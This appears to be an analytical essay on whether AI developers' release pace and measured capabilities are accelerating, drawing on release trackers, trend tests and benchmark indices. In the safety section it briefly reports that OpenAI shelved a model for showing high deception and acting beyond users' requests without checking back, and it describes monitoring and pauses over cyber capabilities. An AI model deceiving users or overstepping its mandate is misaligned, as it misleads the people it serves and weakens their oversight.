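A later model can be weaker than an earlier one. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to everyone. The interval before Opus 4.7 is therefore nine days if both launches count, or 70 days, measured from Opus 4.6, if only public releases count. Counting only public releases leaves out the strongest model Anthropic had at the time.

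Some launches happen in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on September 3 that OpenAI was giving GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying customers "in the coming days". Other companies sell a model as a preview and later drop the label without changing the weights, in which case the preview date counts as the release date. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may offer a model on its own website before publishing the weights. Other people can then train and publish variants, which can be miscounted as the original developer's releases.

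OpenAI sells its models in tiers, with Astra at the top and cheaper models such as Sol and Luna below it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes a model that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on several kinds of work for a fifth of the price. The launch of GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 therefore did not raise the highest level of capability that OpenAI offered. An analyst who wants to know how fast that level rises should compare each Astra model with the previous one.

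The time between releases depends heavily on which models are counted. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the next Astra model to November 17, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra first launched. Counting GPT-6.1 Sol as well splits that period into intervals of 26 and 49 days.

The definition also treats a light update the same as an entirely new model. If a company gives an existing base model two more weeks of post-training, the result counts as a release because its weights are new. Version numbers do not reliably distinguish the two, because companies choose them freely and often do not disclose which models share a base.

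### Faster work and overlapping work

When a company develops several models at once and staggers their start dates evenly, a simple relationship holds:

**release interval = development time per model ÷ number of models in development**

If a company takes 12 months to develop each model and works on one at a time, it releases one a year. If it works on three at a time, with staggered starts, it releases one every four months, although each still takes 12 months and nobody works any faster.

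AI-assisted engineering can shorten the interval between model releases by reducing development time or by letting the same staff work on more models at once. Shorter development time lets engineers apply lessons from one model to the next sooner. When models overlap more in development, the next model is already well under way when the last one comes out, so it may be too late to change its design.

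More computing power can shorten each training run or let a company overlap its runs. Suppose a run takes 90 days on 100,000 chips. With 150,000 chips it would take 60 days, if the calculation divides perfectly among them. If the company instead buys a second cluster of 100,000 chips and starts its runs 45 days apart, a model finishes training every 45 days, though each run still takes 90. The company could also use the new chips to train a larger model, which raises the gain per release instead of shortening the time between releases.

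### More releases from the same progress

A company can also shorten the interval by changing what it releases, most simply by post-training the same base model several times and releasing each version. If it pretrains a new base model once a year, releasing one version of each gives an interval of 12 months, while releasing four gives an interval of three months. The later versions may be real improvements, but the next base model arrives no sooner.

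Anthropic brought out three Opus models between February and May 2026, numbered 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, according to the newsletter post *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* The version numbers suggest updates rather than new generations, but they don't show whether the three share a base model.

Companies can also shorten the time between releases by releasing an improvement in pieces. A company that used to save up a year's work for one flagship can publish each part when it is ready. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) attributes part of the recent shortening to this change and calls it a "one-time unlock". Segreto argues that any further halving will need a new mechanism, such as faster training or automated research.

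A company could keep dividing its work into smaller releases, but each one requires tasks that take as long for a small release as for a large one. Staff have to test the model, document it and prepare to serve it, and customers have to check that their software still works with it. If these tasks take a team two weeks per release, the team spends about 4% of the year on them with one release and half the year with 13. AI could shorten these tasks and make even smaller releases worthwhile, in which case faster engineering would reduce the time between releases without adding to total progress.

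Product tiers have a similar effect. A company that updates each of its three tiers every three months, on staggered dates, releases a model every month on average, but this isn't evidence that any tier is improving faster. Between its two Astra launches in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and then GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes both as part of an effort to offer near-flagship performance at lower cost. Cheaper models can still be a real technical advance, and they help researchers by letting them run more agents on the same chips.

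Competition gives companies a reason to use all of these methods. Customers who use a model through an API can often switch to a rival's by changing a few lines of code, so Segreto expects any developer that slows down to lose revenue within a quarter. A company under this pressure will save less of its work for a later launch.

A company facing competition may also spend less time on testing. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's safety framework that allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But competition does not always stop a company from slowing down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the decision could put the two companies on different release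 timelines while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Firefox's six-week schedule

Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, shows how far a company can shorten its release interval by policy alone. In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a major version every six weeks, partly because it was losing users to Google's Chrome, which already had such a schedule. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared Firefox versions from before and after the change.

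| Firefox version | Release date | Days until the next major version |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | January 21, 2010 | 425 |
| 4 | March 22, 2011 | 91 |
| 5 | June 21, 2011 | 56 |
| 6 | August 16, 2011 | 42 |
| 7 | September 27, 2011 | 42 |
| 8 | November 8, 2011 | 42 |

The time between Mozilla's releases fell to a tenth of its former length within a few months, far too quickly for a change in the engineers' abilities to explain it. Mozilla put less into each version and stopped holding releases until every planned feature was ready. Engineers switched off unfinished features and left them for the next version, which was only six weeks away.

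Mozilla also overlapped its work on successive versions. New code went into a test channel called Nightly, then through two more, Aurora and Beta, before reaching ordinary users. Each version moved up one channel every six weeks, so four consecutive versions were in testing or general release at any time. Users got a new version every six weeks, but each feature took 12 to 18 weeks to reach them after developers added it, because it spent up to six weeks in Nightly and six each in Aurora and Beta.

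Mozilla said after its first six-week release that small, frequent releases improve quality, but the evidence was mixed. Khomh and colleagues found that engineers fixed bugs faster under the new schedule, with no significant difference in the number of bugs reported per day after release. But crashes tended to happen sooner after the user started the browser. In a later study of the same project, *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle* (2016), da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues noted that there was little empirical evidence that rapid schedules bring finished fixes and features to users more quickly. Integrating code can add further delays.

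Mozilla's release schedule is only partly comparable to AI releases, because Mozilla could postpone individual browser features and release the rest, while a company that stops a pretraining run halfway gets a model that is weaker overall. Post-training is easier to divide, so frequent updates to the same base model are the closest match to Mozilla's schedule.

### Long training runs and scarce chips

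At the growth rate Epoch AI found, about 1.4-fold a year, a 90-day training run would become a 176-day run in two years. Longer runs also lengthen the interval between new base models if the next run needs the same chips, or if researchers want to see how one model turns out before settling the design of the next. If neither is true, the company can start the next run before the current one ends and keep the interval short.

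Chip shortages lengthen training runs. The time a run takes is the number of calculations it needs divided by the number the cluster performs per day, so a company that loses half its chips needs twice as long to train the same model. A popular model can also cause a shortage, because the chips that serve it to customers are not available to train the next one.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, may face a severe version of this problem. Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, but since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to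 a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. It could instead keep to its schedule by training smaller models, but each release would then bring smaller gains.

### Safety work before and after training

A company may hold back a model because of its capabilities or its behavior, and OpenAI did so for both reasons in 2026. The first reason applied to Astra, whose possible hacking skills led OpenAI to tighten its security in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that did not meet the stricter requirements.

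OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the company put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a large run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

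Some of the burden continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. With the same number of chips, the company can therefore run only about 83% as much of that inference as before. Staff are also expected to stop the affected work if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

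In the second case, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) welcomed the decision but argued that it should not be up to a private company.

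The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) noted that it was the first 6.1 model to reach the public and that GPT-6 Sol had only just come out. A count of all OpenAI's models would therefore show rapid releases in the week the company cancelled its flagship.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, as the company's new frontier model. It came out 17 to 47 days after the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on which day in October that release was planned for. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in mid-October, there would have been two intervals between flagship releases, of about six and five weeks, instead of one of 75 days. The pace of research could have been the same in either case. OpenAI had developed GPT-6.1 Astra far enough to test it, and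 its researchers could still learn from it.

### Internal use and public release

Anthropic's research staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, when they answered the poll about it. Selected organisations got access in April, and the public got a model of that class on June 9, when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's researchers therefore had such a model at least ten weeks before the public, and may have used it to develop Fable 5.

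The end of development is also hard to date. According to Keverenge, an OpenAI employee said that the company made substantial changes to GPT-6.2 in the last three or four days before its launch and that some early reviewers had missed them. The more useful date for the feedback loop is the day a model becomes good enough to help with research.

If "wait" means the time from that day to the public release, then:

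**public interval = internal interval + (wait for the new model − wait for the previous model)**

A constant wait has no effect on the interval between releases. If a company spends three months testing every model while working on the next one, each release comes three months later, but the releases are no further apart. This differs from the earlier example with two months of fixed steps, where each cycle had to finish before the next could start. The public interval differs from the internal one only when the wait changes.

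The two can even move in opposite directions, as in these invented examples.

| Company and model | Ready for internal use (month) | Wait (months) | Public release (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Company A, second model | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Company A, third model | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Company B, first model | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Company B, second model | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Company B, third model | 10 | 3 | 13 |

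Company A speeds up development, cutting its internal interval from six months to four, but its public interval rises from seven months to eight because it tests the third model for much longer. Company B's development slows and its internal interval grows from four months to six, but its public interval falls from four months to three because it halves the wait before releasing its third model, perhaps to keep up with a competitor.

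A wait like Company A's need not weaken the feedback loop, since staff can use the model before the public can. But some safety work happens before staff get access. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use them, and its pauses in the summer of 2026 interrupted training. Such delays slow the loop as well as the release schedule, because researchers wait longer for a new model's help. They could still save time if they prevent another incident like the one that forced OpenAI to shut down part of its research infrastructure in July.

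## What release dates can and cannot show

Release dates are public and easy to collect, so people who suspect that AI development is speeding up often look at them first. Release counts differ because analysts disagree about which models to include. In 2026, a new model appeared more than once a day by one count and about once every six weeks by another.

### Why the counts disagree

The loosest counts of model releases include almost everything. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which covers 470 models, listed 37 releases in the 30 days to early November 2026. It lists variants such as GPT-6.1 Terra Pro and GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal separately. It counts 16 Anthropic releases in 180 days, but Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list only eight model launches over roughly the same period. Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* puts the industry's pace at two new models every three days.

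Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, uses a tracker of 223 releases from ten large developers. It leaves out fine-tuned versions, research checkpoints and models for images, audio or video. The last exclusion makes a big difference. Between August 26 and September 22, 2026, Google (2026) released nine models to software developers, but eight were for speech, music or video, and the ninth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was a general-purpose language model.

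| Count | What it includes | Average time between releases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LM Market Cap | Models and variants from all providers | 0.8 days |
| Tunguz | New models from AI developers | 1.5 days |
| Keenable | Public language models from ten developers | 3.9 days |
| Epoch AI | Models that took the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 41 days |

Another published count gives a median gap between releases of 37.5 days in 2023 and 11 days in early 2026. Keenable's mean gaps are much shorter, at 17.4 days in 2023 and 3.9 days in the first seven months of 2026. The other count probably includes fewer models, about a third as many for 2023. If releases came at random at a constant rate, a median gap of 37.5 days would correspond to a mean of about 54 days, or seven releases a year, while Keenable's tracker lists 21 for 2023. The use of medians doesn't explain the longer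 gaps, because a median is usually lower than a mean when releases come in bursts. For example, gaps of 1, 2, 5, 12 and 30 days have a mean of 10 but a median of 5.

The two counts agree better on the trend. Releases became 3.4 times as frequent in one and 4.5 times as frequent in the other. But growth in Keenable's count slowed over time. Releases rose by 162% from 2023 to 2024 and by 53% the year after. The pace in the first seven months of 2026, about 94 releases a year, was only 12% above the 2025 total.

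### Release dates at three companies

Release patterns are clearer when each company is counted separately. Epoch AI has published dates and ECI scores for models released up to August 13, 2026, and these data can be used to count releases in two ways. The strict count includes only models that scored higher than every earlier model from the same company. The loose count is the number of days on which the company released at least one scored model.

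These are the strict releases in the last two years of the data.

| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 12, 2024: o1-mini | Oct 22, 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Sep 24, 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro (updated) |
| Dec 17, 2024: o1 | Feb 24, 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Dec 11, 2024: Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Apr 16, 2025: o3 | May 22, 2025: Claude Opus 4 | Jan 21, 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
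| Jun 10, 2025: o3-pro | Aug 5, 2025: Claude Opus 4.1 | Mar 31, 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Aug 7, 2025: GPT-5 | Sep 29, 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jun 5, 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro (updated) |
| Oct 7, 2025: GPT-5 Pro | Nov 24, 2025: Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 18, 2025: Gemini 3 Pro |
| Dec 11, 2025: GPT-5.2 Pro | Feb 5, 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 19, 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Feb 5, 2026: GPT-5.3 Codex | Apr 16, 2026: Claude Opus 4.7 | Aug 13, 2026: Gemini 3.7 Flash |
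| Mar 5, 2026: GPT-5.4 Pro | May 28, 2026: Claude Opus 4.8 | |
| Apr 23, 2026: GPT-5.5 Pro | Jun 9, 2026: Claude Fable 5 | |

The next table adds the year before and shows the number of releases in each year ending August 13. The figure in brackets is the average interval between releases in days, which is the length of the year divided by the number of releases.

| Company and definition | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
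|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, strict | 3 (122) | 5 (73) | 5 (73) |
| OpenAI, loose | 6 (61) | 10 (37) | 9 (41) |
| Anthropic, strict | 2 (183) | 4 (91) | 6 (61) |
| Anthropic, loose | 4 (92) | 4 (91) | 10 (37) |
| Google, strict | 2 (183) | 5 (73) | 3 (122) |
| Google, loose | 5 (73) | 11 (33) | 9 (41) |

OpenAI and Google released models more often in the second year, but only Anthropic sped up in the third. Its increase looks much larger under the loose definition, which includes cheaper tiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model "does not advance our capability frontier". Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which had come out six weeks earlier.

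A single tier can also keep a steady schedule while the company's total number of releases rises. When Opus 5 launched in July 2026, 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Opus 5 model, details here* noted that the two-month gap since the last Opus matched the earlier pace. From Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the intervals between Opus releases were 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. Anthropic also added the Fable tier during that time, which raised its total.

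The strict definition has a different weakness, because a tiny difference in score can decide whether a model counts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, 2026, scored 161.1 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, and the margin of error is several points. If Sol had scored one point higher, OpenAI would have had six strict releases that year instead of five. Sol is also a different kind of product from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was a premium version. Sol beat the standard GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points.

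The interval between models also depends on the choice of date. In a separate dataset, Epoch AI gives o3 a publication date of December 20, 2024, and a release date of April 16, 2025, which are three and 120 days after o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro first appeared in March 2025, but Google Cloud dates the stable version to June 17.

### Two companies faster, three not

In June 2026 SwiftAlerts tested Mollick's suggestion that even limited self-improvement should make companies release models faster. It counted major public models that five companies released between early 2023 and mid-2026, leaving out minor updates. It then calculated how many each company had released in the latest four quarters.

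| Company | Total since early 2023 | Latest four quarters | Trend according to SwiftAlerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | Roughly tripled |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | More than doubled |
| Google | 8 | 4 | Flat until a burst in spring 2026 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | Declining |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | Steady |

This is the pattern Mollick described, but it rests on very few releases. A threefold rise to six a year means Anthropic started from about two. If its rate had never changed, eight releases over two years would still split at least as unevenly as six to two about 29% of the time by chance. The test also used much of the history that had prompted Mollick's remark, so it could check his description but didn't independently test the idea behind it.

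Release counts can miss models when a company changes its product names. SwiftAlerts counted Meta's models called Llama 1 to Llama 4 and concluded that Meta had released no leading model since April 2025. But Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. Epoch AI gives it a score of 152.6, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and well above any Llama model.

Later events also made the contrast between the companies less clear. Google released new Flash models on July 21, August 13 and September 2, at intervals of 23 and 20 days, and then Gemini 4 Argon on October 13. In early September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind its rivals' pace.

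SwiftAlerts accepts that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could also explain the pattern. It favours a feedback loop as the explanation because Anthropic and OpenAI use their own coding tools to build their next models. But both companies also had more money and were attracting prominent researchers, so comparing them with Meta and DeepSeek can't isolate the effect of the tools.

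### How long the best model stays on top

Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI took another approach in July 2026, using ECI scores to measure how long each model remained the best available. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads was o1's, at 98 days.

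Leads became much shorter in early 2024, and there is only weak evidence that they have shortened further since. In Epoch AI's more recent data, leads that began in 2024 lasted 66 days on average, and those that began in 2025 lasted 44. The average for 2026 is at least 47 days if it includes Claude Fable 5, which had led for 65 days when the data ended. The three leads that both began and ended in 2026 averaged 41 days.

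Statisticians call an unfinished interval "censored". Leaving censored intervals out biases the average downwards, because the longest ones are the most likely to be unfinished when the data end. The 65 days for Fable 5 include 19 when it led the index but the public couldn't use it, because Anthropic suspended access three days after launch and restored it on July 1.

Epoch AI treats any increase in score as a change of leader, even when it falls within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points. ProPakistani reported this latter change of leader in June, but Epoch AI's July analysis still ranked GPT-5.5 Pro first. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, which can reorder models that are nearly tied.

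The choice of index can greatly change how quickly the gaps between leading models appear to shrink. Keenable followed 27 successive leaders on an index called temperature2 and averaged the latest gaps between them. The same calculation with Epoch AI's leaders gives a much more gradual decline in the average gap.

| Average of the latest five gaps between leaders | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
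|---|---|---|---|
| temperature2, from Keenable | 147 days | 16 days | 28 days |
| ECI, from Epoch AI's dates | 58 days | 48 days | 41 days |

One index suggests that leaders changed nine times as often after a single year, then less often again, while the other shows a modest, steady increase. Neither measures how much better each new leader was. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says that improvements between leaders now come faster but are smaller.

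### Pooling, start dates and unfinished intervals

A more basic problem is that counts combining several companies can rise just because more companies are releasing models. If five companies each release a model every 60 days, on staggered dates, a new model appears every 12 days on average. If five more companies do the same, one appears every six days, although no company has sped up. The average time between releases can even shrink while every company slows down. With twenty companies that each take 90 days, a new model would appear every 4.5 days.

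New companies account for part of the increase in Keenable's count. Mistral and DeepSeek made 53 of the 223 releases, and the first model Epoch AI lists from each dates from autumn 2023, so they could add very little to the 2023 total but much more to later totals. How long a leader stays on top also depends on the number of companies, because each new competitor could overtake the leader.

Pooling also makes it risky to project release dates into the future. Segreto imagines the industry reaching one release a day around 2029, with each release adding a small gain in capability. He expects this to multiply capability two- to threefold each year, though he says the result depends on whether each release makes the next one easier. But if 30 companies each release a model every 30 days, the industry averages one release a day while each company completes only about 12 rounds a year. A gain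 at one company improves the next model at another only if the second company can learn from that gain or use the first company's model in its own work.

For a single company, the choice of start and end dates can create most of a trend. After GPT-4, OpenAI took 392 days to release a model with a higher ECI score. The next 12 such intervals, from April 2024 to April 2026, were 34, 85, 37, 96, 120, 55, 58, 61, 65, 56, 28 and 49 days.

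| Intervals included | Average of earlier intervals | Average of later intervals |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 117 days | 53 days |
| Without the 392 days after GPT-4 | 71 days | 53 days |
| Also adding the wait for GPT-6 Astra | 71 days | 64 days |

Between GPT-4 and April 2026, OpenAI's releases became more than twice as frequent. The increase is about a third if the data begin a year later. It almost disappears if the data include the next interval, the 133 days until OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. None of these date ranges is obviously wrong, so a trend deserves confidence only if it holds across all of them.

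### A trend test on Anthropic's dates

The Laplace trend test, a standard tool in engineering for judging whether machines fail more often as they age, avoids some of these problems. It asks whether events cluster towards the end of a period more than chance would explain. If releases happen at random at a constant rate, their average date should fall near the middle of the period. If they become more frequent, it falls later. The test measures how far the average is from the middle in units of the variation that chance would produce:

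**U = (average release day − T/2) ÷ (T/√(12n))**

T is the length of the period in days and n is the number of releases. When the release rate is constant, U falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The period's start and end dates shouldn't depend on the releases. The time since the last release then counts too, because a long gap at the end moves the average release date further from the end of the period.

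Under the loose definition, Anthropic has 18 release dates in the three years from August 13, 2023, a period of 1,096 days. The first is day 100, when Claude 2.1 came out, and the last is day 1,076, when Opus 5 did. The calculation has three steps:

1. The average release day is 698.6, which is 150.6 days after the midpoint, day 548.
2. The expected variation is 1,096/√(12 × 18), or 74.6 days.
3. U is 150.6/74.6, or 2.02.

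This is just above 1.96, so a constant rate would produce a result this extreme, in either direction, slightly less than 5% of the time. The same test on the other dates from Epoch AI gives weaker results.

| Company | U, loose definition | U, strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.0 (18 dates) | 1.7 (12 dates) |
| OpenAI | 1.2 (25 dates) | 1.0 (13 dates) |
| Google | 1.5 (25 dates) | 0.4 (10 dates) |

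All six values are positive, which is consistent with every company having sped up somewhat, but only one passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Six independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, so that single result isn't strong evidence. With so few dates, the test could also easily miss a real change at OpenAI or Google.

More recent launches strengthen the case for Anthropic. The company released four more models between September 1 and October 7, 2026, and Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Extending the period to November 10 raises U to 2.8. But the test assumes that releases are independent, and Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 belong to one family released within 15 days. Counting them as one launch lowers U to 2.3, which is still significant.

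Anthropic's publication rate has therefore very probably risen, but a significant result does not show why, how much each model improved on the last, or whether one faster round helped bring about the next. The dates of Firefox's major releases from January 2008 to December 2011 also give a U of 2.3, because Mozilla adopted a six-week schedule. The test does not show that a rate is still rising either, because a single jump halfway through the period can produce the same value as a steady climb.

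### Predictions that separate compounding from competition

Competition and self-accelerating development can both shorten the time between releases, but they should differ in other ways.

| What to measure | If development accelerates itself | If competition alone is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per release | Stays the same or grows as intervals shorten | Tends to shrink as companies release their work in smaller pieces |
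| Staff and computing power | Progress keeps getting faster even when both stay fixed | Progress gets faster only while the company adds more of them |
| Timing | A company speeds up after its own staff start using a better model | Companies speed up when rivals put pressure on them |
| Time between models for internal use | Shortens from one round to the next | May not change, even if public releases become more frequent |
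| Shape of the change | Development time keeps falling over several rounds | Intervals settle at a new level after each change of schedule |

Public release dates are relevant mainly to the last row, where the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's strict releases rose from two a year to four and then six, so the intervals between them shortened twice in a row. OpenAI's strict count stayed at five, and releases in the Opus tier have stayed roughly two months apart since the spring of 2026. Three yearly figures are too few to distinguish a continuing process from two separate changes of schedule.

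Steady release intervals wouldn't rule out compounding. A company that releases a model every two months, each a bigger improvement than the last, has the same release dates as one on that schedule whose progress isn't accelerating.

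## Whether AI capabilities are improving faster

Release dates don't show how much better each model is than the last. Analysts can measure this by plotting benchmark scores over time and comparing the slope in different periods. The acceleration factor is the present rate of improvement divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. If the best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 15, the factor is 1.5. The speedup could come from AI help with research, more chips, a new training method, or training that targets the benchmarks.

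The ECI is suited to comparing rates of progress. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the scale is linear, so a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. A slope is meaningful only when compared with another, and the steeper one indicates faster progress. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overstate what some models can do.

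### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for acceleration on four measures. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes half the time. That logarithm has risen roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI built the other two measures itself, an index of mathematics benchmarks and one based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

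Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Stays constant |
| Two separate lines | Differs between reasoning models and earlier ones |
| Line with a possible bend | Changes once, if the data support a change |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
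| Power law | Keeps rising, at a pace the data determine |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite by a fixed date |

Developers train reasoning models, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024.

Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, because a flexible curve can match past scores closely and still predict badly. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to scores up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of the next six months. It then repeated this through the rest of the data, adding one data point at a time.

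Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, to check that the answer did not depend on the choice of models:

1. Every model that beat all earlier ones
2. The main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
3. The best score available on each day
4. The same daily series, with a straight line drawn from each record to the next

Drawing those straight lines, which is called interpolation, keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Suppose AI improves by 1 point a month, but developers switch from one release a year to one every two months. Under yearly releases, the average of the best available score rises by 12 points each year. In the year of the switch it rises by 17, because users no longer wait up to a year for improvements that already exist. The year after, it rises by 12 again. With interpolation, the average rises by 12 points every year.

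Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, however Epoch AI prepared the data. Across those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted scores best. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores then rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Doing well within its tight limits may not depend on the skills that developers have recently trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

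This result leaves open whether progress compounds. Two straight lines describe a single change to a faster but steady pace, while the exponential and hyperbolic curves describe progress that keeps getting faster. On individual measures, several of these curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

The three measures that show acceleration also consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. Progress on work that is harder to grade may not have accelerated as much. Agreement among the three measures is also weaker evidence than it would be if they tested unrelated skills.

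### A speed-up before coding agents

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change on the ECI to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90% faster. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October of that year. Both changes came before Claude Code, so coding agents cannot have caused them. Epoch AI points to reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

The April date is five months too early for reasoning models, but it need not be exact. A bent line fitted to scores that jump suddenly has to steepen before the jump to meet the later scores, so a jump in September can produce an estimated bend in spring. OpenAI's scores did jump that September. Its best model scored 128.9 in August 2024, and o1-mini, released 37 days later, scored 136.4. Over the previous 17 months, OpenAI's best score had risen by only about 3 points.

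The size of the acceleration is uncertain because the early scores are few and imprecise. GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in April 2024, at 127.3. The best score rose by 7.9 points a year up to that point if the trend starts with Google's GLaM in December 2021, but by only 4.2 if it starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Between April 2024 and November 2025, it rose by 16.6 points a year, about twice the first rate and four times the second.

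The episode is a useful precedent for what came later. A new training method roughly doubled the pace of measured progress without AI doing much of the research, and the pace then stayed about the same.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of acceleration at one company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

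The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and includes unreleased Anthropic models. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
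| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its earlier rate. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after choosing a method. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the estimate depends on that choice, and its low end would mean little acceleration.

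METR's overall judgement concerns "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and checkable answers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR did not think the result would necessarily carry over to broader, less defined work. It also notes that the estimate might be too high because Anthropic's models may have become overfitted to benchmarks and because the company's earlier growth was comparatively slow.

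The slow start may explain part of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the recent rise is catching up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores would then be misleading, and the pooled figure of 1.4 would be a poor guide to Anthropic.

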